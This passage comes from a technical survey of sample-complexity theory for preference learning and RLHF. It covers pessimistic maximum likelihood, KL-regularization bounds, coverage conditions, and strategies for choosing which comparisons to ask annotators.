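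The expected loss therefore approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n>1$, but their proof covers only $n>500$. The bound also holds for smaller $n$, since the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every $n \geq 2$. Once $a_2$ has beaten $a_3$, the fitted first weight can turn negative only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are compared at least six times and $a_1$ wins more than 80% of those comparisons, which has a probability of about 2% at most.

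Meanwhile, the parameter error in the data norm goes to zero as $n$ grows. Only one of the $n$ comparisons depends on the first weight, so an error of 2.36 in that weight contributes just $2.36/\sqrt n$, or 0.024 with 10,000 comparisons.

The example uses a new dataset for each $n$, each with only one comparison involving $a_3$. If a fixed share of the comparisons involved $a_3$, the greedy choice would become reliable as data accumulated. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that depends on $n$ alone, but it doesn't establish how often greedy choice fails on realistic data. Zhu and colleagues connect this result with the overoptimization seen in practice, where true reward rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward model.

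### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to rank options by how good they are sure to be. Their pessimistic MLE has four steps:

1. Fit $\hat w$ by maximum likelihood and compute the covariance $\Sigma$ of the feature differences.
2. Form the set of all permitted weights $w$ with $\|w-\hat w\|_\Sigma\le\beta_n$, where $\beta_n$ is the MLE error bound. This set contains $w^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
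3. Choose a baseline vector $v_0$. For each option $v$, find its lowest advantage over the baseline among all weights in the set. Ignoring the length limit, this is
$$L(v)=\hat w\cdot(v-v_0)-\beta_n\,\|v-v_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$
4. Return the option with the highest $L(v)$.

The same steps work for policies. If $\Sigma$ is not invertible, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity to it, as in the MLE bound.

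The proof is short. Let $\hat v$ now be the option that the algorithm returns. If $w^\star$ is in the set, the true advantage of $\hat v$ over the baseline is at least $L(\hat v)$, which is at least $L(v^*)$. And $L(v^*)$ falls short of the true advantage of $v^*$ by at most twice its penalty. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$w^\star\cdot v^*-w^\star\cdot\hat v\;\le\;2\beta_n\,\|v^*-v_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\frac{2C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\|v^*-v_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

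The bound here has no term for the option the optimizer picks, because that option's lower bound already accounts for its uncertainty. The greedy bound, by contrast, contains the distance between $v^*$ and the picked option. Without that term, the data only have to cover the best option.

The coverage coefficient $\Lambda=\|v^*-v_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ measures how uncertain the best option's advantage over the baseline remains given the data. In effect, $n$ comparisons give as much information about this advantage as $n/\Lambda^2$ comparisons aimed at exactly that difference, so with $\Lambda=10$, 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to 100. The inequality also holds if any other policy replaces the best one on both sides. The algorithm therefore performs nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well, even if poor coverage of the best policy causes it to miss the optimum.

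No algorithm can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues show that, over all problems with coverage coefficient at most $\Lambda$ (measured with a zero baseline), every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ for large enough $n$. This lower bound matches the upper bound in $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$, but not in the factor $1/\gamma$.

In the counterexample, Zhu and colleagues use a baseline of zero, the feature vector of $a_3$, so the lower bound for $a_3$ is exactly 0. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the lower bounds for $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at most their true values, −0.9 and −1, so the algorithm picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. The coverage coefficient of $a_4$ is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is nearly 1, so the bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

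This success depends on the baseline $v_0$. Subtracting it doesn't affect the greedy choice, but it changes every penalty. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data. In their counterexample that is the vector of $a_2$, which leads the algorithm to a bad choice. With this baseline, the data establish that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are close, but a single comparison cannot establish that $a_3$ or $a_4$ beats $a_2$. The algorithm therefore stays with $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 with high probability, whereas the greedy choice loses 0.27 on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage coefficient is now about $\sqrt n$ and the bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Since the algorithm moves away from the baseline only on good evidence, the baseline must itself be an acceptable choice.

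When the whole reward model is a neural network, nobody can compute the confidence set directly. Zhu and colleagues mention several heuristic substitutes and suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy serves a similar purpose.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one prompt, with true reward $r$, reference policy $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\eta$, the objective is

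$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

Its maximizer $\pi^*$ assigns each option $a$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}$. Replacing $r$ with an estimated reward $\hat r$ gives the learned policy $\hat\pi$. A small change in $\hat r$ shifts the probabilities slightly, whereas a greedy choice would either stay the same or switch to another option.

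If every estimated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, Latham and Moharrami's analysis gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min\Big\{2\varepsilon,\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}\Big\}.$$

To derive it, write $\xi(a)=r(a)-\hat r(a)$ for the error. Under the estimated reward, $\hat\pi$ is optimal, and it beats any other policy $\pi$ by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$. Taking $\pi=\pi^*$ and switching back to the true reward gives

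$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\xi]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\xi]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi).$$

Dropping the last term leaves at most $2\varepsilon$, as in the basic lemma. Keeping it gives the quadratic bound. Errors can only cause a loss if $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ put their probability in different places, and the KL term grows as they move apart. A standard inequality for KL divergence states that, whatever $\pi^*$ is,

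$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\xi]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\le\eta\log\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{\xi/\eta}\big].$$

Subtracting $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\xi]$ centres the errors, which lie in an interval of width $2\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the result by $\eta\cdot(2\varepsilon)^2/(8\eta^2)=\varepsilon^2/(2\eta)$.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.3$, the loss is at most 0.017, compared with 0.2 from the basic lemma. The quadratic bound is smaller whenever $\varepsilon<4\eta$. Since $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the quadratic bound shrinks as $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many. Errors in a learned constraint, unlike errors in the learned objective, still enter linearly.

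### Regularized value is not true value

$J$ includes the penalty, so a small loss in $J$ means $\hat\pi$ is close to the best policy *given* the penalty. Suppose a prompt has two responses with equal reference probability, and one is better by 0.19. If the estimate is 0.1 too low for the better response and 0.1 too high for the worse one, it favours the worse response by 0.01.

A greedy choice loses 0.19 in true value. With $\eta=0.3$, the learned policy picks the better response 49% of the time, and the ideal regularized policy picks it 65% of the time. The learned policy's loss in $J$ is 0.016, just under the bound. But compared with always giving the better response, the learned policy loses 0.097 in true value, and the ideal regularized policy loses 0.066. The penalty therefore causes most of the learned policy's shortfall, and more data will not remove that part.

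A weaker penalty reduces this shortfall but makes the quadratic bound worse. If the best response has reference probability $p$, the expected true value of $\hat\pi$ is below that of the best response by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}+\eta\log\frac1p .$$

The best choice of $\eta$ brings this down to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$, which is again linear in $\varepsilon$ and is larger than $2\varepsilon$ for $p$ below 13.5%. When estimates are equally accurate everywhere, this argument gives no reason to expect the penalty to improve true value. The case for the penalty is that estimates usually get worse far from the reference policy, and the penalty keeps the learned policy where the data are.

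### Fast rates and what they assume

The quadratic bound still requires accurate values for every option. Researchers have since asked how much of this the $1/n$ rate really needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) was the first to obtain the faster rate for RLHF, assuming sufficient coverage by the reference policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, explain where coverage enters. The loss satisfies

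$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_m}\big[(\hat r(a)-r(a))^2\big],$$

where $\pi_m$ is the optimal policy for some reward between $r$ and $\hat r$. Nobody knows $\pi_m$ in advance, so the earlier analysis required good coverage of every option.

Pessimism removes this difficulty. If $\hat r$ underestimates every reward, moving from $r$ toward $\hat r$ takes probability away from the options with the largest errors. The expected squared error is then greatest under $\pi^*$, so the data only have to cover the options that the optimal policy uses. Zhao and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that some coverage of the optimal policy is necessary. Their main theorem assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, and they extend it to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

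Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach the $1/n$ rate without pessimism. "Greedy" here means that the algorithm uses the estimated reward as it stands; the resulting policy is still random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that no candidate policy can make a response more than $e^{1/\eta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. A small average error under the reference policy therefore limits the error under any candidate, at the cost of an exponential factor. For a fixed batch of comparisons and a finite set of $N$ candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the loss in $J$ is at most

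$$\frac{6}{\eta}\,e^{1+2/\eta}\;C_0\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coverage coefficient $C_0$ is the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses and how often the data contain it, treating the two responses as independent draws. It is close to 1 if there are many pairs and all of them come from the reference policy.

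This is consistent with the counterexample of Zhu and colleagues, where $a_4$ never appears in the data, so $C_0$ is infinite for any reference policy that can produce $a_4$. Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage, but it requires coverage of the reference policy, while Zhao and colleagues require coverage of the optimal policy.

The exponential factor is a serious limitation because the constant in front of $C_0$ grows from about 120 at $\eta=1$ to 43,000 at $\eta=0.3$ and $8\times10^{10}$ at $\eta=0.1$. In simulations with six options, greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative loss than algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty. Those simulations used $\eta=1$ and collected data interactively, so they provide little evidence about weak penalties or fixed batches.

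A weak penalty also delays the fast rate. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle this almost completely for $S$ prompts and $A$ responses with unrelated, directly observed rewards. Let $C^*$ be the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises a response's probability above the reference policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case loss is

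$$\min\Big\{\frac{SAC^*}{\eta\,n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\Big\}.$$

The two terms are equal when $n=SAC^*/\eta^2$, where the loss is about $\eta$. The fast rate therefore starts only once the loss is below roughly the penalty strength $\eta$. With $SAC^*=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$, that takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

| Result | Estimate used | What the data must cover | Loss in $J$ after $n$ samples, up to logarithms |
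|---|---|---|---|
| *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, as restated by Zhao and colleagues | plain | every option | $D^2\log N/(\eta n)$ |
| Wu and colleagues | plain | the reference policy | $e^{2/\eta}C_0\log N/(\eta n)$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | pessimistic | the optimal policy | $D_*^2\log N/(\eta n)$ |
| Ji and colleagues | pessimistic | the optimal policy | $SAC^*/(\eta n)$ or $\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$, whichever is smaller |

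In the table, $D^2$ and $D_*^2$ measure how far two candidate rewards can disagree about an option when they nearly agree on the data. $D^2$ is the value for the worst option, and $D_*^2$ is the average over the options that the optimal policy picks. For linear rewards, the measure is the squared norm $\|v\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the features themselves, because the learner observes rewards. $D_*^2$ is therefore closely related to the squared coverage coefficient of pessimistic MLE.

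*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) likewise states that methods without pessimism require coverage of all policies or incur an exponential factor. Pessimism can also involve large numbers, since $C^*$ can be as high as $e^{1/\eta}$, but only if the optimal policy moves that far from the reference.

The guarantee also depends on the type of penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that for divergences with stronger curvature, such as the chi-squared divergence, a plain estimate achieves the $1/n$ rate with no coverage coefficient, as long as the data come from the reference policy. Such a penalty rises so steeply with the probability ratio that both the learned and the ideal policy stay close to the reference. The guarantee is easier to obtain partly because this restriction makes the ideal policy an easier target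 to match.

### Using the reward model to pick one response

Developers also use reward models to select the top-ranked response from a set, with no penalty. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the true reward lost by this choice falls exponentially, as $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, when the comparisons are sampled from the reference policy. The reward model can identify the best response long before the regularized policy's probabilities are accurate.

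This is consistent with the counterexample because the assumptions differ. Responses are sampled from the reference policy, so comparisons keep accumulating for every response it can produce. Kang also assumes that, under every candidate reward function and for almost every prompt, the best response leads all others by a margin of at least some fixed $m>0$. Two reward functions that differ by less than $m/2$ everywhere must then agree on the best response.

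This assumption is a strong restriction. If it holds for candidates that form one continuous family, they all agree on the best response and there is nothing to learn. The assumption fails for the set of all weight vectors up to a given length, because that set contains the zero vector, under which all responses tie. The exponential rate therefore applies to candidate sets that split into clearly separated groups, such as a finite list of reward functions without near-ties, and not to the linear models of Zhu and colleagues.

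## Choosing which comparisons to ask

The error bounds so far treat the compared pairs as given. An algorithm that picks its own pairs can skip comparisons whose answers it can already predict. How many comparisons this avoids depends mainly on how reliable the answers are, and the simplest case is a judge who never makes a mistake.

### Exact answers

Let $x=v_a-v_b$ as before. A judge who never errs picks $a$ whenever $w^\star\cdot x>0$, so each answer shows which side of the hyperplane $w\cdot x=0$ the true weights lie on. The weight vectors consistent with all the answers so far form a region, and the answer to each informative question removes part of it.

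A counting argument gives the smallest number of questions that any method needs. Suppose that $w^\star$ is a unit vector in $d$ dimensions and the estimate has to be within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. After $q$ yes-or-no answers there are at most $2^q$ possible answer sequences, so the method can produce at most $2^q$ different estimates. Each estimate lies within $\varepsilon$ of at most a fraction $\frac12\varepsilon^{d-1}$ of the unit sphere. Every possible $w^\star$ needs an estimate nearby, which requires

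$$2^q\cdot\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{d-1}\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\;\ge\;1+(d-1)\log_2\frac1\varepsilon .$$

With 768 weights and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 2,549 questions. Finding the best option can take far fewer. If any of 1,000 options might be best, the same argument gives only 10 questions.

Well-chosen comparisons come close to the bound for weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that $O(d\log(\sqrt d/\varepsilon))$ comparisons suffice when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Their algorithm runs a binary search on one coordinate after another. To test whether weight $i$ exceeds a number $c$, it can offer two options, the first higher than the second by $1-c$ in feature $i$ and lower by $c$ in every other feature. Because the weights sum to 1, the first option's value minus the second's is exactly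 $w_i-c$.

With three weights, seven such questions bring the first weight to within 1/256 of the truth, and seven more do the same for the second. The third weight follows from the other two, so the whole vector is within 0.01 of the truth after 14 questions. The counting argument shows that at least 12 are necessary for this set of weights. However, the algorithm chooses the feature differences for each question, and options with those differences may be artificial or impossible to build.

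Random questions do much worse. Suppose one unknown weight lies between 0 and 1, and each comparison reveals whether the weight is above or below some threshold. Bisection narrows the range to 0.002 in nine questions. If the thresholds are random and uniform, the range after $n$ questions averages about $2/n$ in length, so the same precision takes about 1,000 questions.

Some collections of pairs can never identify the weights. Ge and colleagues give the example of pairs in which one option is better on every feature. Every judge with non-negative weights answers these pairs the same way, so the answers contain no information about the weights. Predicting answers is easier than identifying weights. If the pairs are drawn at random and answered exactly, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new comparisons from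 the same source.

Ge and colleagues also point out that noise of a known form can help. A perfect judge gives the same answer every time, so repeating a question adds nothing. If the judge's answers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two options can be estimated from how often each one wins. In the example with dominated pairs, a noisy judge would therefore provide information that a perfect judge does not.

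### The 1/n rate for random pairs

The $1/n$ behaviour of random thresholds extends beyond one dimension. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner who sees pairs of random samples from an unknown distribution. A judge who never errs picks the sample in each pair that is more probable under that distribution.

When two samples come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, the more probable one is the one closer to $\theta$. The judge's answer therefore shows whether $\theta$ is above or below the pair's midpoint. The midpoints cluster around $\theta$, and after $n$ pairs the nearest one on each side is at a distance of order $1/n$. After 10,000 pairs, the interval known to contain $\theta$ is about 0.00035 long on average. Without the judge's answers, the mean of the same 20,000 samples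 estimates $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.007.

The estimator has to use the answers as hard constraints. If it fits a logistic likelihood to perfect answers, the error still falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Jourdan and colleagues therefore choose the most likely parameter that agrees with every answer. They prove that the error is at most of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no estimator can improve on this rate in $n$ in the worst case. Their upper and lower bounds depend differently on the dimension. For Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, the upper bound is of order $d^{3/2}/n$ once $n$ exceeds about $d^2$.

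The theorem needs several conditions besides perfect answers:

- Any two candidate parameters must disagree about some pairs that actually occur.
- The pairs must be informative in every direction around the true parameter.
- Close calls must be common enough, which means that the relevant thresholds have positive density right at the truth.
- A linear approximation to the constraints must not exclude parameters that the real constraints allow.

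Gaussian distributions with known covariance and Laplace distributions with known scale meet the requirements. Exponential distributions fail the disagreement requirement because smaller values are more probable whatever the parameter, so the answers give no information about it. A single wrong answer can also exclude the true parameter. Jourdan and colleagues do not present the estimator as a method for training language models, where a fixed dataset rarely comes from the distribution people consider ideal.

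### Finding a policy by bisection

Shao and colleagues use binary search to choose a policy. In this part, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in value at which the user still answers "indistinguishable".

Each policy $\pi$ has a vector $V$ of expected scores on $k$ objectives, which the algorithm can compute because it is given a model of how actions affect the environment. The user's weights $w^\star$ on these objectives are unknown and non-negative. The algorithm has three stages.

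**Basis policies.** For each objective, the algorithm computes the policy that does best on that objective alone. The user compares these $k$ policies one after another, and the winner becomes the benchmark, with score vector $V_1$. The optimal policy's value is a weighted sum of its $k$ scores, so at least one of the basis policies must be worth at least $1/k$ of the optimum. Allowing for the user's limited perception, the benchmark is worth at least $1/(2k)$ of the optimum when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

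The algorithm then adds policies without asking the user anything. At each step it adds the policy whose score vector has the largest component in a direction perpendicular to the score vectors it already has. It stops when no policy has a component in any such direction. The $k$ specialists would not always work as the basis, because their score vectors can be linearly dependent even when those of the full set of policies span all $k$ dimensions.

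**Value ratios.** For every other basis policy, the algorithm estimates its value as a multiple of the benchmark's:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{w^\star\cdot V_{i+1}}{w^\star\cdot V_1}.$$

Comparing the two policies directly shows only which is better. To measure the ratio of their values, the algorithm uses a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective, such as staying at home instead of taking a route. A mixture that runs the benchmark with probability $\hat\alpha$ and does nothing otherwise has exactly $\hat\alpha$ times the benchmark's value. The algorithm adjusts $\hat\alpha$ by bisection until the user can't distinguish this mixture from the other policy. If the ratio exceeds 1, the algorithm mixes the other policy with doing nothing instead.

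**A linear system.** The estimated weights solve

$$\hat w\cdot V_1=1,\qquad \hat w\cdot\big(\hat\alpha_iV_1-V_{i+1}\big)=0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The first equation only fixes the scale. The algorithm returns the policy that is optimal for $\hat w$.

In a small example, two policies have score vectors $V_1=(10,2)$ and $V_2=(3,9)$, the true weights are $(0.6,\,0.4)$, and $\varepsilon=0.15$. The policies are worth 6.8 and 5.4, so the user prefers the first, which becomes the benchmark. The true ratio is $5.4/6.8\approx0.794$. The search for this ratio can start on the interval from 0 to 1 because the user prefers the benchmark.

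| Question | $\hat\alpha$ | Value of diluted benchmark | Value of second policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.400 | 5.4 | second policy |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5.100 | 5.4 | second policy |
| 3 | 0.875 | 5.950 | 5.4 | diluted benchmark |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 5.525 | 5.4 | indistinguishable |

Bisection stops at 0.8125 after four questions. The second equation becomes $5.125\,\hat w_1-7.375\,\hat w_2=0$, and scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives $(0.59,\,0.41)$. This small error can change which policy is chosen. A third policy with scores $(6,\,7.9)$ is truly worth 6.76, which is 0.04 less than the benchmark, but under the estimated weights it scores 6.779 and the benchmark scores 6.72, so the third policy is chosen.

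In general, the method needs $O(k\log(k/\varepsilon))$ comparisons, close to what the counting argument requires. A version that discards poorly determined equations has suboptimality

$$O\big(k^{13/6}\,\varepsilon^{1/3}\big),$$

treating the horizon and the scale of the user's values as fixed. The simpler version, which keeps every equation, has a bound that grows exponentially with the number of basis policies. To decide which equations to discard, the algorithm must know roughly how large $\varepsilon$ is. It can find out by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted copies of itself until the difference becomes imperceptible.

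### Why the bound is on value and not on weights

Some weights may be almost impossible to learn, so a bound on the distance between $\hat w$ and $w^\star$ would be useless here. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with basis policies that score $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,\eta)$ for a tiny $\eta$. The third weight affects the user's answers only through $\eta$, so an error of $e$ in the corresponding ratio causes an error of $e/\eta$ in the weight. But the algorithm picked the third policy because it had the largest available component in the new direction, so no policy can score more than $\eta$ there, and the error in any policy's value is at most about $e$. The previous section showed that small value errors for every policy are enough for a near-optimal choice.

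The exponent 1/3 comes from choosing which equations to keep. If the algorithm keeps only basis policies whose new component is at least $\tau$, solving the remaining equations amplifies the errors to order $\varepsilon/\tau^2$, and ignoring the discarded directions adds an error of order $\tau$. The two errors balance when $\tau$ is about $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. A user who perceives differences 1,000 times smaller would therefore improve the bound only tenfold. Shao and colleagues leave open whether this dependence is optimal.

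The method requires users to judge random mixtures of policies, which they may find hard. A list of what a car does in each of thousands of situations means little to a passenger. Shao and colleagues show how to represent any policy by at most $k+1$ example trajectories, each with a probability. For example, a commuter might compare a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes one hour. These trajectories reproduce the policy's expected scores exactly, whereas random samples could leave out rare events such as crashes, and users who care only about safety would then see no difference between the policies.

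The method assumes that the "do nothing" policy is worth zero on every objective. This is a strong assumption, because a traveller with a flight to catch may regard staying at home as worse than any route. The ratios would then be wrong even if the user answered every question perfectly.

### When answers are noisy

Binary search fails if a wrong answer makes it discard the range containing the true weights, so Ge and colleagues repeat each question many times and take the majority answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the better option wins a close comparison with probability of about $\frac12+t/4$, where $t$ is the difference in value between the two options, so identifying the better one takes on the order of $16/t^2$ repetitions. To locate $d$ weights within $\varepsilon$, their algorithm may have to resolve differences as small as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d-1}$. With three weights that sum to 1 and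 $\varepsilon=0.01$, a single close question could take on the order of 320,000 repetitions. If the judge's value differences were ten times larger, it would take on the order of 3,200.

Choosing comparisons more carefully cannot restore the exponential rate. In the curvature formula for the Bradley–Terry loss, a comparison that the first option wins with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)(u\cdot x)^2\le\frac14(u\cdot x)^2$ in direction $u$. If the features are bounded, $n$ comparisons therefore provide at most order $n$ information, and the error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

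| Answers | Pairs | Error in the weights after $n$ answers, for fixed $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| exact | chosen | about $2^{-n/d}$ |
| exact | random, under conditions like those of Jourdan and colleagues | $1/n$ |
| Bradley–Terry | random or chosen | $1/\sqrt n$ |

The choice of questions can still change the constant by a large factor. Under the formula, the most informative pairs have very different features but nearly equal values. With equal weights on speed and comfort, car controllers A (9, 2) and C (2, 9) are tied at 5.5. Comparing them gives about four times as much information about the trade-off as comparing A with B (6, 6), even though B is the best controller. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate from earlier answers which options are tied.

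### Volume removal and information gain

Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over possible weights and update it after each answer. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn reward functions from people, develops two criteria for the next question. Volume removal looks for a question that will rule out as much of the distribution as possible, whichever answer comes back. Information gain measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights:

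$$I=h\big(\mathbb E_w[p_w]\big)-\mathbb E_w\big[h(p_w)\big],$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that a judge with weights $w$ picks the first option and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part of it that would remain if the weights were known, which comes from the judge's noise.

Both criteria favour questions that split the distribution in half when answers are exact, but they can differ when answers are noisy. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely, and the judge would pick the first option with probability 90% under one and 10% under the other. The answer gives 0.53 bits of information on average. Comparing an option with an identical copy of itself gives none, since $p_w$ is ½ under both weight vectors. Yet the usual noisy version of volume removal rates the two questions equally, because every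 answer to either question has an average probability of ½ and so appears to remove half of the distribution.

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, used information gain to choose questions for the baseline methods they compared with their own. They cite earlier evidence that information gain leads to faster learning than volume removal and to questions that are easier to answer.

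Neither criterion refers to the options the optimizer will choose from. A question can score well by settling a weight that does not affect the decision, so a high score does not by itself limit suboptimality. The expected value of information addresses this by comparing the expected value of the best choice after the answer with that of the best choice now. However, it is usually calculated only one question ahead. If no single answer would change the choice, every question has a value of zero, even when two answers together would change it.

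Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, found the Bayesian calculations too slow for products assembled from many parts, such as custom laptops. They instead treat each answer as a linear inequality on the weights. If the answers are inconsistent, a slack variable lets the solution violate an inequality with a penalty. An optimizer then jointly chooses two weight vectors and a product for each, so that each product beats the other by a wide margin under its own weights. Asking the user to compare those two products splits the remaining weights roughly evenly. The paper supports the method with experiments but does not bound the final loss.

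### Optimal design and the final choice

Classical experimental design chooses how often to ask each question so as to make the estimate precise. D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the confidence region for $w$, and G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any estimated value gap. For linear models with constant noise, a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the two have the same solution, and that every candidate pair then satisfies

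$$\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\le\sqrt d .$$

This solves the coverage problem of the previous section, where the factor $\|v^*-\hat v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ in the bound for the greedy choice could grow as $\sqrt n$. If the design covers every pair of available options, the factor is at most $\sqrt d$, and the greedy choice loses at most order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Pessimism is then unnecessary for the guarantee.

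*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* notes that the earlier algorithms of Mehta and colleagues (2023) and Das and colleagues (2025) have only worst-case bounds on suboptimality, which do not improve when the problem is easy. The paper also criticizes the usual designs for considering only how uncertain the gap in value between two options is. If the estimated gap is 4 with an error of at most 2, it is already certain which option is better. A gap of 0.2 with an error of at most 0.4 is known more precisely, but the better option is still unclear, so the next question should be about that pair.

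The paper's own design therefore divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap. It chooses the share $\lambda_x$ of questions about each pair $x$ to minimize

$$\max_x\;\frac{\|x\|_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|w^\star\cdot x|},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_x\lambda_x\,p_x(1-p_x)\,xx^\top .$$

Since $w^\star$ is unknown, the algorithm updates the design as answers arrive. It is guaranteed to order every pair in the pool correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of labels it needs adapts to the problem, and the leading term of that number is optimal up to a constant that depends on how strong the preferences can be. In experiments with real preference data, a simpler greedy version needed fewer labels than existing methods.

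If every pair is in the right order, the top-ranked option is the best one and the suboptimality is zero. But ordering every pair correctly can take many more comparisons than making a good choice requires. Under Bradley–Terry, a majority vote needs about 108,000 comparisons to identify the better of two options with 95% probability when they differ by 0.01, and picking the wrong one would lose only 0.01. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues for ordering every pair because a reward model should also rank the responses below the top. Training uses those rankings, but someone who needs only one near-optimal option can stop much earlier.

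### Designs for training language models

Generating a response with a language model is much cheaper than paying a person to judge it, so developers can generate many responses and send only the most informative pairs to annotators. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose these pairs by their effect on the final policy. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implied reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy.

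For a design that asks about pairs in given proportions, they prove that the loss in the KL-regularized objective is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

with high probability once $n$ is large enough. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the optimal policy responds to each parameter. For linear scores, it is the covariance of the features among the responses that the optimal policy produces. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the data covariance from the MLE bound. The trace thus adds up the remaining uncertainty in each direction, weighted by how much that direction matters to the policy. A lower bound of the same form applies to every estimator, on average over a prior distribution of true parameters.

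Suppose there are two independent directions, one nine times as important as the other, and each question tests one of them. D-optimal design splits the questions equally, which makes the trace $9/0.5+1/0.5=20$. The best split for the final policy puts three quarters of the questions on the important direction and reduces the trace to $9/0.75+1/0.25=16$. An equal split therefore requires 25% more labels for the same bound.

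The best design depends on the true parameter, which nobody knows before collecting the labels. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that optimal designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy's parameter for the true one and prove that this works nearly as well if the optimal policy is close to the reference. Their theorem also assumes that the policy family can represent the optimum and that the design covers every direction the comparisons can identify. The constants in their upper and lower bounds can differ greatly when preferences are strong, because the trace does not account for lopsided comparisons being less informative.

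In a simulation with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, the loss from their design was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, a D-optimal method, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another selection method. Picking responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy worked poorly; the responses that policy produces most often are not necessarily the most informative to compare.

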